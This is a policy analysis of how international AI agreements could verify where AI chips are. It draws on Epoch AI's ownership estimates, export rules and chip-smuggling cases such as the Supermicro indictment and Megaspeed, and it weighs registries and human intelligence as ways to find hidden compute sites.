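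These numbers are H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives Epoch AI's total in the same unit. The breakdown by owner is also consistent with these numbers. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the five hyperscalers' share at 71%, or about 14.3 million. Adding CoreWeave and xAI brings this to 15.7 million, so the "traced" chips appear to belong to seven companies.

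| Owner | Million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.3 | Nvidia's revenue, analysts' estimates and the companies' own chip programmes |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | Company filings |
| xAI | 0.55 | Power capacity of its sites |
| Chinese companies, through official channels | 1.12 | Sales of chips made for the Chinese market and estimates of Huawei's output |
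| Everyone else | 3.36 | What is left after subtracting the rest |

Inspectors count physical chips, so comparing these figures with an inventory requires converting them from H100-equivalents. The older A100 counts for about a third of an H100-equivalent, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. The chips that CoreWeave added in 2025 average a little over two H100-equivalents each. So a million H100-equivalents could be more than 3 million A100s or fewer than 500,000 recent chips.

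"Traced" also overstates what Epoch AI did, because its researchers divided totals among companies and did not follow individual chips. The Chinese figure isn't broken down by company, and it assumes Huawei sold everything it made. The 3.36 million in the last row includes chips whose owners are well known. Tesla, for example, has said it has 120,000 H100-equivalents for training. Smaller cloud companies probably own most of the rest, and national laboratories own some.

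As of late November 2026, the published figures still ended with 2025, so they were almost a year out of date. The world's stock of AI computing tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and Epoch AI's data on sites suggests how much it has grown since. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the 96 sites in that data would hold about 15 million H100-equivalents. If that is 46% of world capacity, as Epoch AI estimates, the world total is now very roughly 33 million.

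It is much easier to find out who owns chips than where they are, because a company's accounts cover all its chips, while researchers have to locate its buildings one at a time. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the 78% traced to a company with the 15% that Epoch AI had then placed at identified sites. The share placed at identified sites is now 46%, still well below 78%.

### Do the untraced chips limit the size of a hidden site?

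Koopmanschap and Barten start from the 4.5 million untraced H100-equivalents and expect that further work could trace all but about a million of them to an owner. That remainder would be a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

Even if this limit is right, it is very loose. A site with a million H100-equivalents would be about as large as Colossus 2. The same computing capacity could instead fill 100 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or 10,000 sites of 100, and the limit does not rule out either arrangement.

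The supposed limit is also no larger than the errors in the data. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its failure to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. The mistake had added about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the entire supposed limit. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million, a range of 1.4 million. Any error in the estimate for a large owner changes the "other" category by the same amount.

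A deeper problem is that a chip with a known owner can still be hidden. If Google owns 5 million H100-equivalents, 2% of them would fill a site of 100,000, and an estimate based on its spending would be the same wherever those chips were. Google has no evident reason to hide a site, but a government violating an international agreement could ask or order a domestic company to provide chips from its existing stock. Similarly, most of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents attributed to China are probably in the country, but sales records don't show whether any of them are together in one place.

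The limit also fails if the recorded sales are false. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Most seem to have gone through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies, so sales records would place them in the "other" category. Some may be recorded under a named buyer who no longer has them, and tracing them to that buyer would wrongly remove them from the remainder. Epoch AI assumes no such diversion among Nvidia's largest customers.

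A safer limit would subtract only the chips that someone has confirmed are in a known place:

largest possible hidden cluster = chips produced − chips confirmed at known sites

At the end of 2025, 15% of the total 20.2 million H100-equivalents were at identified sites, so the upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster was about 17 million. Epoch AI has since located a much larger share, but the total has grown to 33 million, and the 54% still unlocated is about 18 million. Even these figures are optimistic, because Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at a site from the outside and doesn't count them. The money and electricity required would be enough to prevent anyone from building a hidden cluster anywhere near that large, but sales records can't lower the limit unless inspectors also check where the chips are.

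The untraced chips are more useful for judging what a private group could do, because such a group can't order Google to hand over its chips. It would have to buy new ones through smaller sellers, find second-hand ones or rely on diversion, and the supply from each is limited.

### Proposals for better records

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, seven of which include a chip registry, an official record of who holds each chip and where. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number when it finished the chip. The seller and buyer would report each transfer, and the final owner would report the chip's address. Unlike Epoch AI's data, a registry would cover individual chips, so an inspector could visit an address and compare the serial numbers there with the registry.

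Custody checks would track chips in transit. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would follow every new chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. Governments would presume that any transfer out of the monitored system was forbidden, and would halt production at any factory whose output they couldn't track. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work because so few factories exist, but they concede that chips are easier to divert in transit when a violator needs fewer of them.

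Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose 2% of the chips a company had registered were missing, as in the Google example above. An inspector who looked for 150 registered chips, picked at random, would have about a 95% chance of finding that at least one was missing (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). This works only if the inspector chooses the chips and the company can't move them before the visit. A single missing chip could also be a broken one that nobody had removed from the list.

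A registry could start tracking new chips at the factory. Registering the millions already in use would be harder, because their current owners would have to declare them. Owners would leave out any chips they wanted to hide, so officials would have to compare the declarations with old sales and customs records.

Customs records already give investigators some of this information. In a study published in September, C4ADS (2026) traced diverted chips through six months of government records, together with trade data. It counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned and concluded that the true volume was almost certainly higher. Trade data can also show how much a company buys. For example, C4ADS cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. At $30,000 per chip, that is at most about 150,000 chips,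 and fewer if the total includes complete servers. Customs records usually don't show whether the importer then sent the goods elsewhere.

Financial intelligence means tracing payments through bank records, loans and reports of suspicious transactions. Only two of the eight proposals include it. It should work best for large sites, because few buyers can pay for 10,000 H100-equivalents without a bank, a lender or investors. The cost of a site with 100 would be ordinary for a business. Payments also cross borders, and a bank in a country that refuses to cooperate won't share its records.

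Suppliers of cooling and power equipment also keep useful records. They know where they delivered the equipment and how much heat or electricity it can handle, whereas a chip invoice may give only the buyer's head office. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5–10 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that they are rare on small buildings, so an order for several of them at a small building would be worth investigating. Cooling equipment for a 1 MW facility is not distinctive, so a supplier's customer list would be much less helpful unless the product was designed specifically for AI servers.

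### The US rules of November 2026 and Nvidia's tracking tool

The American rule released on 16 November 2026, which took effect on 19 November, will create some of these missing records, mainly about users. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there.

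The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores 15,832 (1,979 × 8), so about 758 of them reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 750. That many H100s need about 1.1 MW of IT power, roughly a tenth of the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. Linked data centres that share work are counted together towards the threshold.

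A supplier that wants to show it did not know of a forbidden use has to obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, notes that "knowledge" includes awareness that a forbidden use is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. If the data centre refuses to provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten.

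The rule also applies after the sale, so a data centre that starts renting restricted amounts of computing power to a Chinese company needs authorisation for chips it already has. Operators that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Their applications should give the bureau names and locations it may not have had, though only for operators that apply.

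Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if reported monthly. Each report must identify the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any further end users, the product, the quantity and the date. Together, the licence applications and monthly reports would form a partial registry of lawful shipments to these countries. But the National Law Review's list of the required details doesn't include serial numbers, so officials couldn't identify a particular chip from a report alone.

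The rule also changes the records at the start of the supply chain, by making it harder for foundries and packaging companies to show that an advanced processor is not a restricted data centre chip. If the chip's designer or its ultimate parent is in certain groups of countries, including China and the five above, the designer generally needs approval or authorisation. Foundries and packaging companies therefore have to find out where their customers are and who controls them.

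Suppliers will hold the records about end users, and the bureau will see them only if it asks or if the supplier applies for a licence. The rule is meant to find customers linked to restricted countries, so a large American or European tenant of an overseas data centre could remain unknown.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November that the country's data centres will have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could then check one figure against the other. A site that had imported 10,000 H100s should need about 14.5 MW of IT power when they are all running. If it used half as much for months, officials could ask whether some of the chips were idle or had gone elsewhere. Many users of Malaysian sites are foreign, since Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data centre capacity in Johor, a Malaysian state next to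 Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

Nvidia, under investigation by Congress over possible diversion, announced its own measures soon after the American rule. It will require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. It also promised to apply the new remote-access rules worldwide and to continue checking customers' sites after delivery. The tool could supply the confirmed locations that sales records lack, and update them more often than inspectors could visit. However, the requirement covers only some sites, and Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the checks. If a chip stopped reporting, an inspector would have to visit the site to find out whether it had failed, been switched off or been moved.

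## What happens when the sales records are false?

Smuggling cases are the best test of sales records, because smugglers have strong reasons to falsify them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but selling those chips inside China is legal. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to twice what the manufacturer charges. In most of the cases below, the records listed a plausible buyer in a permitted country, and investigators needed other evidence to show that the chips had gone elsewhere.

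### Supermicro and the buyer in Bangkok

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers made by Supermicro, a US company, to China. The three are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; a general manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office; and an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and false documents named it as the end user. The company then allegedly had many of the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

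The $2.5 billion is the amount sold. Prosecutors give a minimum for the amount diverted only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. Epoch AI assumes in its model that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers were diverted. The indictment supports this assumption, because it alleges that most of the servers went to China and that the buyer could not have stored or used so many.

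Prosecutors call the buyer Company-1. Bloomberg identified it as OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and reported that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was among the final customers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Alibaba denied any business ties with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers, and said its data centres had never used banned Nvidia chips. Reuters could not immediately reach OBON. Supermicro says it is not a defendant, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. The charges against the three defendants are unproven.

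If the allegations are true, American officials had badly underestimated the trade. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, so $510 million would be about 16,000. Those 16,000 chips would have come from one manufacturer's servers in a few weeks, yet in July 2025 officials thought that only about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China in total. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports, citing Bloomberg, that officials now believe smugglers have brought in more than 115,000.

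Before the charges became public, Supermicro's compliance staff audited the servers in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later inspected them. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the second inspection to December. Prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for both inspections by filling a rented warehouse with non-working replicas. They don't say whether the replicas fooled either team.

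The most damaging evidence was surveillance footage of two men preparing the replicas and encrypted messages in which the defendants discussed how many servers to order and where in China to send them. Someone looking for the chips would most want to know those destinations, which the sales records didn't contain.

The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first made investigators suspicious. The charges came about ten months after the alleged shipments of April and May 2025, and up to two years after the first sales. According to Epoch AI, the Commerce Department had privately put shipments to Company-1 on hold long before the indictment.

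Journalists had described similar deception eight months before Supermicro's audit. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found that smugglers copied serial numbers onto other servers before inspections. In mid-2024, the same site had interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

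The case also exposes a weakness in proposals for a chip registry, which would rely on reports from both the seller and the buyer. Prosecutors allege that employees of the seller worked with executives of the buyer. If so, their reports would have matched. An inspector would also have needed to check the identity of a working chip, because a serial number on a label is weak evidence of which chip it is.

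### Operation Gatekeeper and the Taiwanese servers

Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation in Texas, concerned chips that smugglers bought inside the United States. The Wire China reports that in the first purchase, in October 2024, a company called Hao Global paid the computer maker Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 circuit boards that can each connect up to eight H100s. Lenovo's compliance team heard that the chips were for an American end user, but the actual buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The next month, a courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Hong Kong via Singapore.

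A sale within the United States needs no export licence, so export-control officials had little reason to look at Lenovo's paperwork. The false information entered the export records only when the goods left the country. According to The Korea Times, the ring allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, so a search of shipping records for Nvidia's name would also have missed the goods.

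Investigators linked the ring to shipments worth at least $160 million and broke it up in 2025, no more than 15 months after the first known purchase. Hao Global paid $22,500 per chip if every board was full. At that price, $160 million would buy about 7,100 H100s. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 in its database, which is the number believed, according to a plea deal, to have reached China. The $160 million may include shipments that investigators stopped.

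The Taiwanese case is smaller still, with alleged shipments to China of 74 servers worth about $40 million, according to GZERO Media. *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over exports of the B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had previously said that such servers were too big to smuggle, but the accused allegedly moved them with forklifts and shipping containers.

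That works out to about $540,000 per server, a plausible price for one with eight chips. At eight chips each, the 74 servers would hold 592 chips, or about 1,500 H100-equivalents. Nvidia only began selling the B300 in 2025, so the shipments can't have been much more than a year old when the charges came. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) reports that prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung had detained people in a server-smuggling investigation by 1 July. Taiwanese authorities can demand an exporter's records and question its staff, so they could act faster than American officials tracing servers through several countries.

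Some of the people who check the records may also have been involved in smuggling. Nvidia requires buyers of its most powerful servers to certify where and how they will use them, and to accept inspections. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Supermicro often leave these checks to local salespeople, who benefit from further sales. It also reports that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. In a separate American case, agents arrested four people in November 2025, and the indictment describes one as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025).

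### Megaspeed's uncounted chips

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, bought even more chips than OBON. It was supposed to run them in data centres in Southeast Asia, and by November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 chips, worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia staff visited its sites and counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate.

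The missing chips could have gone to China, but they might also have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia's staff didn't visit. According to a letter from Senator Cotton's office, American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Epoch AI therefore assumes only that somewhere between none and all of the 50,000 reached China. There is more direct evidence about a smaller number of servers, which Megaspeed allegedly acquired and which ended up at a technology company in Shanghai.

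According to Tom's Hardware, officials became suspicious when they noticed that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its disclosed data centres could hold. Nvidia put the company on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, about two years after Megaspeed was founded, after the Commerce Department raised questions about an executive. A few months later, a *New York Times* investigation made the allegations public and put the purchases at about $2 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

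Even after American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises together in 2025 and questioned the executive, Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her. Singapore is still investigating alleged false declarations about server purchases. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said that Megaspeed's chips never physically entered the country. The United States has since put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist, and its criminal investigation was still open on 1 December 2026. Huang denies that Nvidia broke any export laws and says he didn't think Megaspeed was sending chips to China, according to GZERO Media.

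A Chinese gaming company, 7Road, owned Megaspeed until 2023, and it now belongs to Swiftdata, a Singaporean firm. C4ADS could not establish who owns Swiftdata, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Even an accurate invoice made out to Megaspeed would therefore leave the real owner of the chips unknown.

### Could the buyer have hosted what it bought?

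Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed a problem with OBON's purchases: the company didn't have the data centre capacity to run the servers. This check needs only the number of chips and the power each one uses:

IT power needed = number of chips × power per chip

The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server and other computing equipment. The seller compares the result with the capacity the buyer owns or has leased. According to Engadget, OBON would have needed 100 MW of capacity.

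That figure is plausible, though perhaps low. Epoch AI assumes that half of the 80,000 chips were B200s, which it counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. If a B200 uses power as efficiently as the B300s at Meta's Prometheus site, it needs about 2.2 kW. If the other half were H100s at 1.45 kW each, all the chips together would need about 146 MW. The price gives a lower estimate. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for a complete 66 MW site, but OBON spent the money only on servers, so a site for all of them would have to be larger than 66 MW.

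Thailand had little room for such a site. According to Mondaq's *Thailand Data Center Entry Kit*, the country had about 350 MW of working data centre capacity in 2024. Bangkok's independent data centres, which rent space to many customers, had about 105 MW, and OBON would have needed almost as much as all of them combined. A new 100 MW site would also have been easy to find, since it is ten times the minimum size that satellites can reliably detect, so officials who doubted the sales records could have looked for the building.

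Nvidia rejects the criticism. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that "a startup's growth plan in a friendly nation is an opportunity for America" and not a warning sign. The company argues that a start-up can use servers as collateral to raise money and secure data centre space, so it may reasonably buy them before it has anywhere to put them.

Thailand's investment board approved at least 38 data centre projects in 2025, with a combined capacity of about 2,066 MW, six times what the country had the year before. Many legitimate buyers there must have been planning for buildings that didn't exist yet, so a buyer's lack of data centre space on the day of the order is weak evidence of smuggling.

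But the excuse becomes less convincing with time. OBON's purchases continued through 2024 and 2025, and in August 2025 Supermicro's auditors were still inspecting servers in a warehouse. Servers lose value as newer chips come out, so a company with hundreds of millions of dollars of them in storage loses money every month. A seller could accept a growth plan at first, then ask for a signed lease or a grid connection agreement before shipping more.

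The table applies the same calculation to the other cases. It uses Thailand's 2024 capacity for comparison, although only OBON's servers were supposed to stay in Thailand.

| Purchase | Approximate value | Chips | IT power needed | Compared with Thailand's 350 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers sold to OBON | $2.5 billion | 80,000 | 146 MW | 42% |
| Megaspeed's uncounted chips | $1.7 billion | 50,000 | 103 MW | 29% |
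| Servers in the Taiwanese case | $40 million | 592 | 1.3 MW | 0.4% |
| Hao Global's first order | $10.8 million | 480 | 0.7 MW | 0.2% |

The check works well for OBON and Megaspeed because few companies have 100 MW to spare. It would have been almost useless for the smaller purchases. Any sizeable data centre company could have room for another 1.3 MW, and a false end user in the United States could easily claim to have 0.7 MW. A smuggler could make a large purchase look like these smaller ones by splitting it among many buyers, so sellers and officials would have to add up orders from related companies before doing the calculation.

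Even a clear mismatch shows only that the chips probably aren't where the buyer says they are. Megaspeed's imports had exceeded its capacity for some time before officials noticed, and more than a year later officials still hadn't said publicly where the excess chips were.

### What C4ADS found in tenders and customs records

C4ADS looked for restricted chips in public records at both ends of the smuggling routes. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examines Chinese procurement contracts dated between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions in six cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Kunming, had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan (about $1.7 million).

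Many of the chips were small items in large orders, and the sellers were often regional companies that Nvidia had not authorised. In one contract, a state-owned telecommunications institute ordered four A100s as part of a communications management system. Another record was only an invitation to bid, from a maritime university in Shanghai that wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to operate a container terminal by remote control.

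C4ADS's full study, published in September 2026, added trade data from Southeast Asia. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. One Hong Kong company accounted for $8.7 million on one day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls. Some of the most valuable shipments had no recorded weight, freight or insurance cost, which cast doubt on the rest of their paperwork.

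Other searches of public records have produced similarly small totals. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a research group, used export data to find six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060. An earlier C4ADS study found purchases worth $6.48 million in several years of Chinese government records.

At about $30,000 per chip, the two totals in C4ADS's 2026 study come to roughly 500 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 smuggled chips, so C4ADS found about one chip for every 900 in that estimate. The two figures cover different periods, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

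C4ADS could count a chip only if a document named it. Such a search misses chips that smugglers relabel or describe falsely, so it works best where nobody tried to hide them. The tenders also come mostly from public institutions, while a private company can buy thousands of chips from a broker without inviting public bids. A study of tenders will therefore miss the largest buyers.

C4ADS's totals may also include chips that nobody smuggled, because sellers may have bought them before the United States tightened its rules. Reuters could not determine whether this was the case for similar tenders it examined in 2024, according to the South China Morning Post. A tender doesn't prove delivery either. A study of more than 3,800 Chinese military tenders found 540 requests for specific models, nearly half for the A100 and A800, but The Wire China notes that the records don't show whether the military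 received the restricted items.

Tenders are still valuable because they name the final user, which the sales records in the smuggling cases concealed. For example, The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* describes how Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research in Xi'an, bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, or more than $60,000 per chip. The university signed five contracts this year to rent computing power from Chinese companies. Those contracts could be more useful for finding sites, because a company that rents out restricted chips may have many more of them in a data centre.

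### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Epoch AI built two models to estimate all chip smuggling, including the part that left no public record. One starts with chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains, and the other with chips for sale in China. Since a smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, the two models should produce about the same total.

The diversion model begins with a database of allegations from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduce this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and then increase it to allow for smuggling that nobody detected:

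total diverted = alleged amount × share that is accurate ÷ share detected

A simplified version of the calculation uses a single number for each input. Three-quarters of Supermicro's 141,000 H100-equivalents, half of Megaspeed's 111,000 and all of the roughly 30,000 in other cases add up to about 190,000. Epoch AI assumes that the reporting is about 80% accurate overall, which lowers the estimate to about 150,000. It also assumes that journalists and authorities have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, which raises the estimate to about 610,000. The full model uses a range for each input and has a median of 530,000.

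The detection rate matters most, and there is no direct evidence for it. The researchers based it partly on their estimates of detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). They also reasoned that catching a repeat smuggler exposes earlier shipments, which makes detection more likely than for other illegal trades. Their range is 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper limit as 60%. In the simplified calculation, a 10% rate gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and an 80% rate gives 190,000.

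The model also depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for almost 90% of the alleged amount. No court has confirmed either allegation. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a warehouse, the simplified estimate would fall by nearly 30%.

The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, which gives about 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so the total would be about 146,000. The model allows for higher sales between April and July 2025, when the United States had blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China.

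Most of the evidence for this model comes from people in the trade. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The *Financial Times* reviewed sales contracts from mid-2025 and estimated that they covered more than $1 billion worth of chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS (2025) warns that the data are patchy and probably unreliable. A seller might advertise chips it doesn't have, or several might advertise the same ones.

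The resale model's median is 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI averages the two models' simulated results, with more weight on diversion, to reach its published median of 660,000 and range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end of that range is higher than the lower end of either model (180,000 for diversion and 230,000 for resale). Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging causes this. The result would be easier to justify if the models used independent evidence, but several cases appear in both, and some of the servers in the *Financial Times* investigation may be the same ones as in the Supermicro indictment.

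Other estimates are similar, but they are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. ChinaTalk, whose median for the same two years is 452,000 H100-equivalents, started from the think tank's estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale model uses several of the same assumptions.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is about 240 times the value of all the shipments that C4ADS identified. At the average price in the Supermicro case, it would represent roughly 100,000 chips.

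This comparison can detect servers even if their paperwork doesn't mention a restricted chip, as long as one country records the shipment and the other doesn't. But trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips. Epoch AI describes the pattern only as consistent with smuggling. The totals also don't identify importers or addresses, so to find out where the servers went, investigators would need the individual customs declarations or someone who had handled the goods.

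## What can human intelligence find that documents cannot?

Human intelligence is information obtained from people. Someone who had handled AI servers, for example, could tell an investigator where they went and perhaps whether anyone had switched them on. Inspectors may interview staff openly under an agreement. An intelligence service may recruit a source who stays in the job and reports in secret, or question a defector who has left. Police can pose as buyers or sellers of chips. Analysts can also track where specialists work without speaking to any of them.

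No human source is publicly known to have exposed a hidden AI facility. The nearest examples concern smuggling and sites that were never secret. Participants in eight smuggling networks described their deals to journalists, and an industry expert told Epoch AI that several of Meta's buildings in New Albany were ordinary data centres, but none of these accounts led anyone to an unknown site. The best evidence on what human sources can do comes from the search for secret nuclear and biological weapons programmes.

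### Who knows about a site

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI agreement, point out that a data centre depends on many people, including researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors. The table shows what each could probably reveal.

| Person | Location | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder or electrician | Yes | Floor space and power supply | Usually only that it is a data centre |
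| Cooling technician | Yes | How much heat the equipment can remove | Rarely |
| Hardware vendor | A delivery address, which may be a warehouse | Number and model of chips sold | What the buyer claimed |
| Data centre operator | Yes | Chips installed and power used | The customer's name, but perhaps not the work |
| AI researcher | Perhaps not, if working remotely | Chips used for their own project | Yes, often in detail |

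An investigator would usually need at least two sources, or one source and a document, to identify an AI computing site, because people who know where a site is often don't know its purpose, and the researchers who do may never have seen it. For example, a technician might remember installing equipment that can remove 10 MW of heat. That is enough cooling for up to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the site could just as well hold ordinary servers.

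People are most useful when documents don't contain the information investigators need. A data centre's operator knows who its tenants are, and anyone who works in the server hall knows whether the chips arrived. In the Supermicro case, any participant in the defendants' encrypted conversations could have told investigators where to look.

### What the proposals ask for

The MIRI draft includes two uses of human intelligence, one of which is meant to enforce a ban on certain AI research. The United States and China would interview researchers who had worked on banned topics or who now work on related ones, and the researcher's own government could oversee the interview. The treaty's staff would monitor whether these people changed jobs, and the two countries would place auditors in high-risk organisations.

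This seems feasible because the group is small. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors listed for six leading AI models. After allowing for companies that publish no such list, they estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Hardly any of the people in the first four rows of the table are among those 5,000. The interviews might reveal a secret project, but investigators would still have to find its chips.

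Monitoring employment has a similar limitation. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 mainly to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills, rather than to detect projects they had already joined. An older example did involve detection. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He was right, but he couldn't learn from the missing papers where the laboratories were. The same clue would be weaker today because many AI companies already publish little about their best work.

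The draft also uses human intelligence to find the chips themselves. Each government should locate every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents within ten days of the agreement taking effect, partly by interviewing people who build and maintain data centres. Scher and colleagues rate interviews as very useful to a government searching its own territory for clusters as small as 100 H100-equivalents, but only somewhat useful to foreign inspectors, whatever the cluster's size. A government can question anyone at home, whereas foreign inspectors would mostly do spot checks. Scher and colleagues rate undercover operations highly for finding small domestic clusters but give them no rating for international use, because running them in another country would violate its sovereignty. All these ratings are based on their judgement, not on tests.

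The draft relies on national intelligence agencies to find secret state projects. It would not create an international spy service. Scher and colleagues write that this would be unprecedented and seems unnecessary, because governments already have strong reasons to watch each other. Agencies would pass what they learned to the treaty's technical body, which would have to protect their secrets but also give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered. If an American agency reported a hidden site in China, the Chinese government would receive the report and might work out who the source was, so an agency with a good source would probably withhold what it knew.

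This problem extends beyond the MIRI draft. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, calls it the disclosure dilemma, in which a state knows about a violation but can't reveal it without exposing how it found out. In the report, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that intelligence can support an agreement on AI but can't be relied on to verify one. Security practices change, and an agency with good access to a rival's programme this year may lose it the next.

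Researchers disagree more about interviews. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that interviews and whistleblower programmes are "likely to be effective" for checking many kinds of claims. In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues see severe limitations when the stakes are high, because a state could keep inspectors away from anyone who had witnessed a violation, or choose only loyal people for the prohibited work. Aaron Scher co-wrote both reports and the MIRI draft, although the Oxford report notes that its authors don't all agree with every claim.

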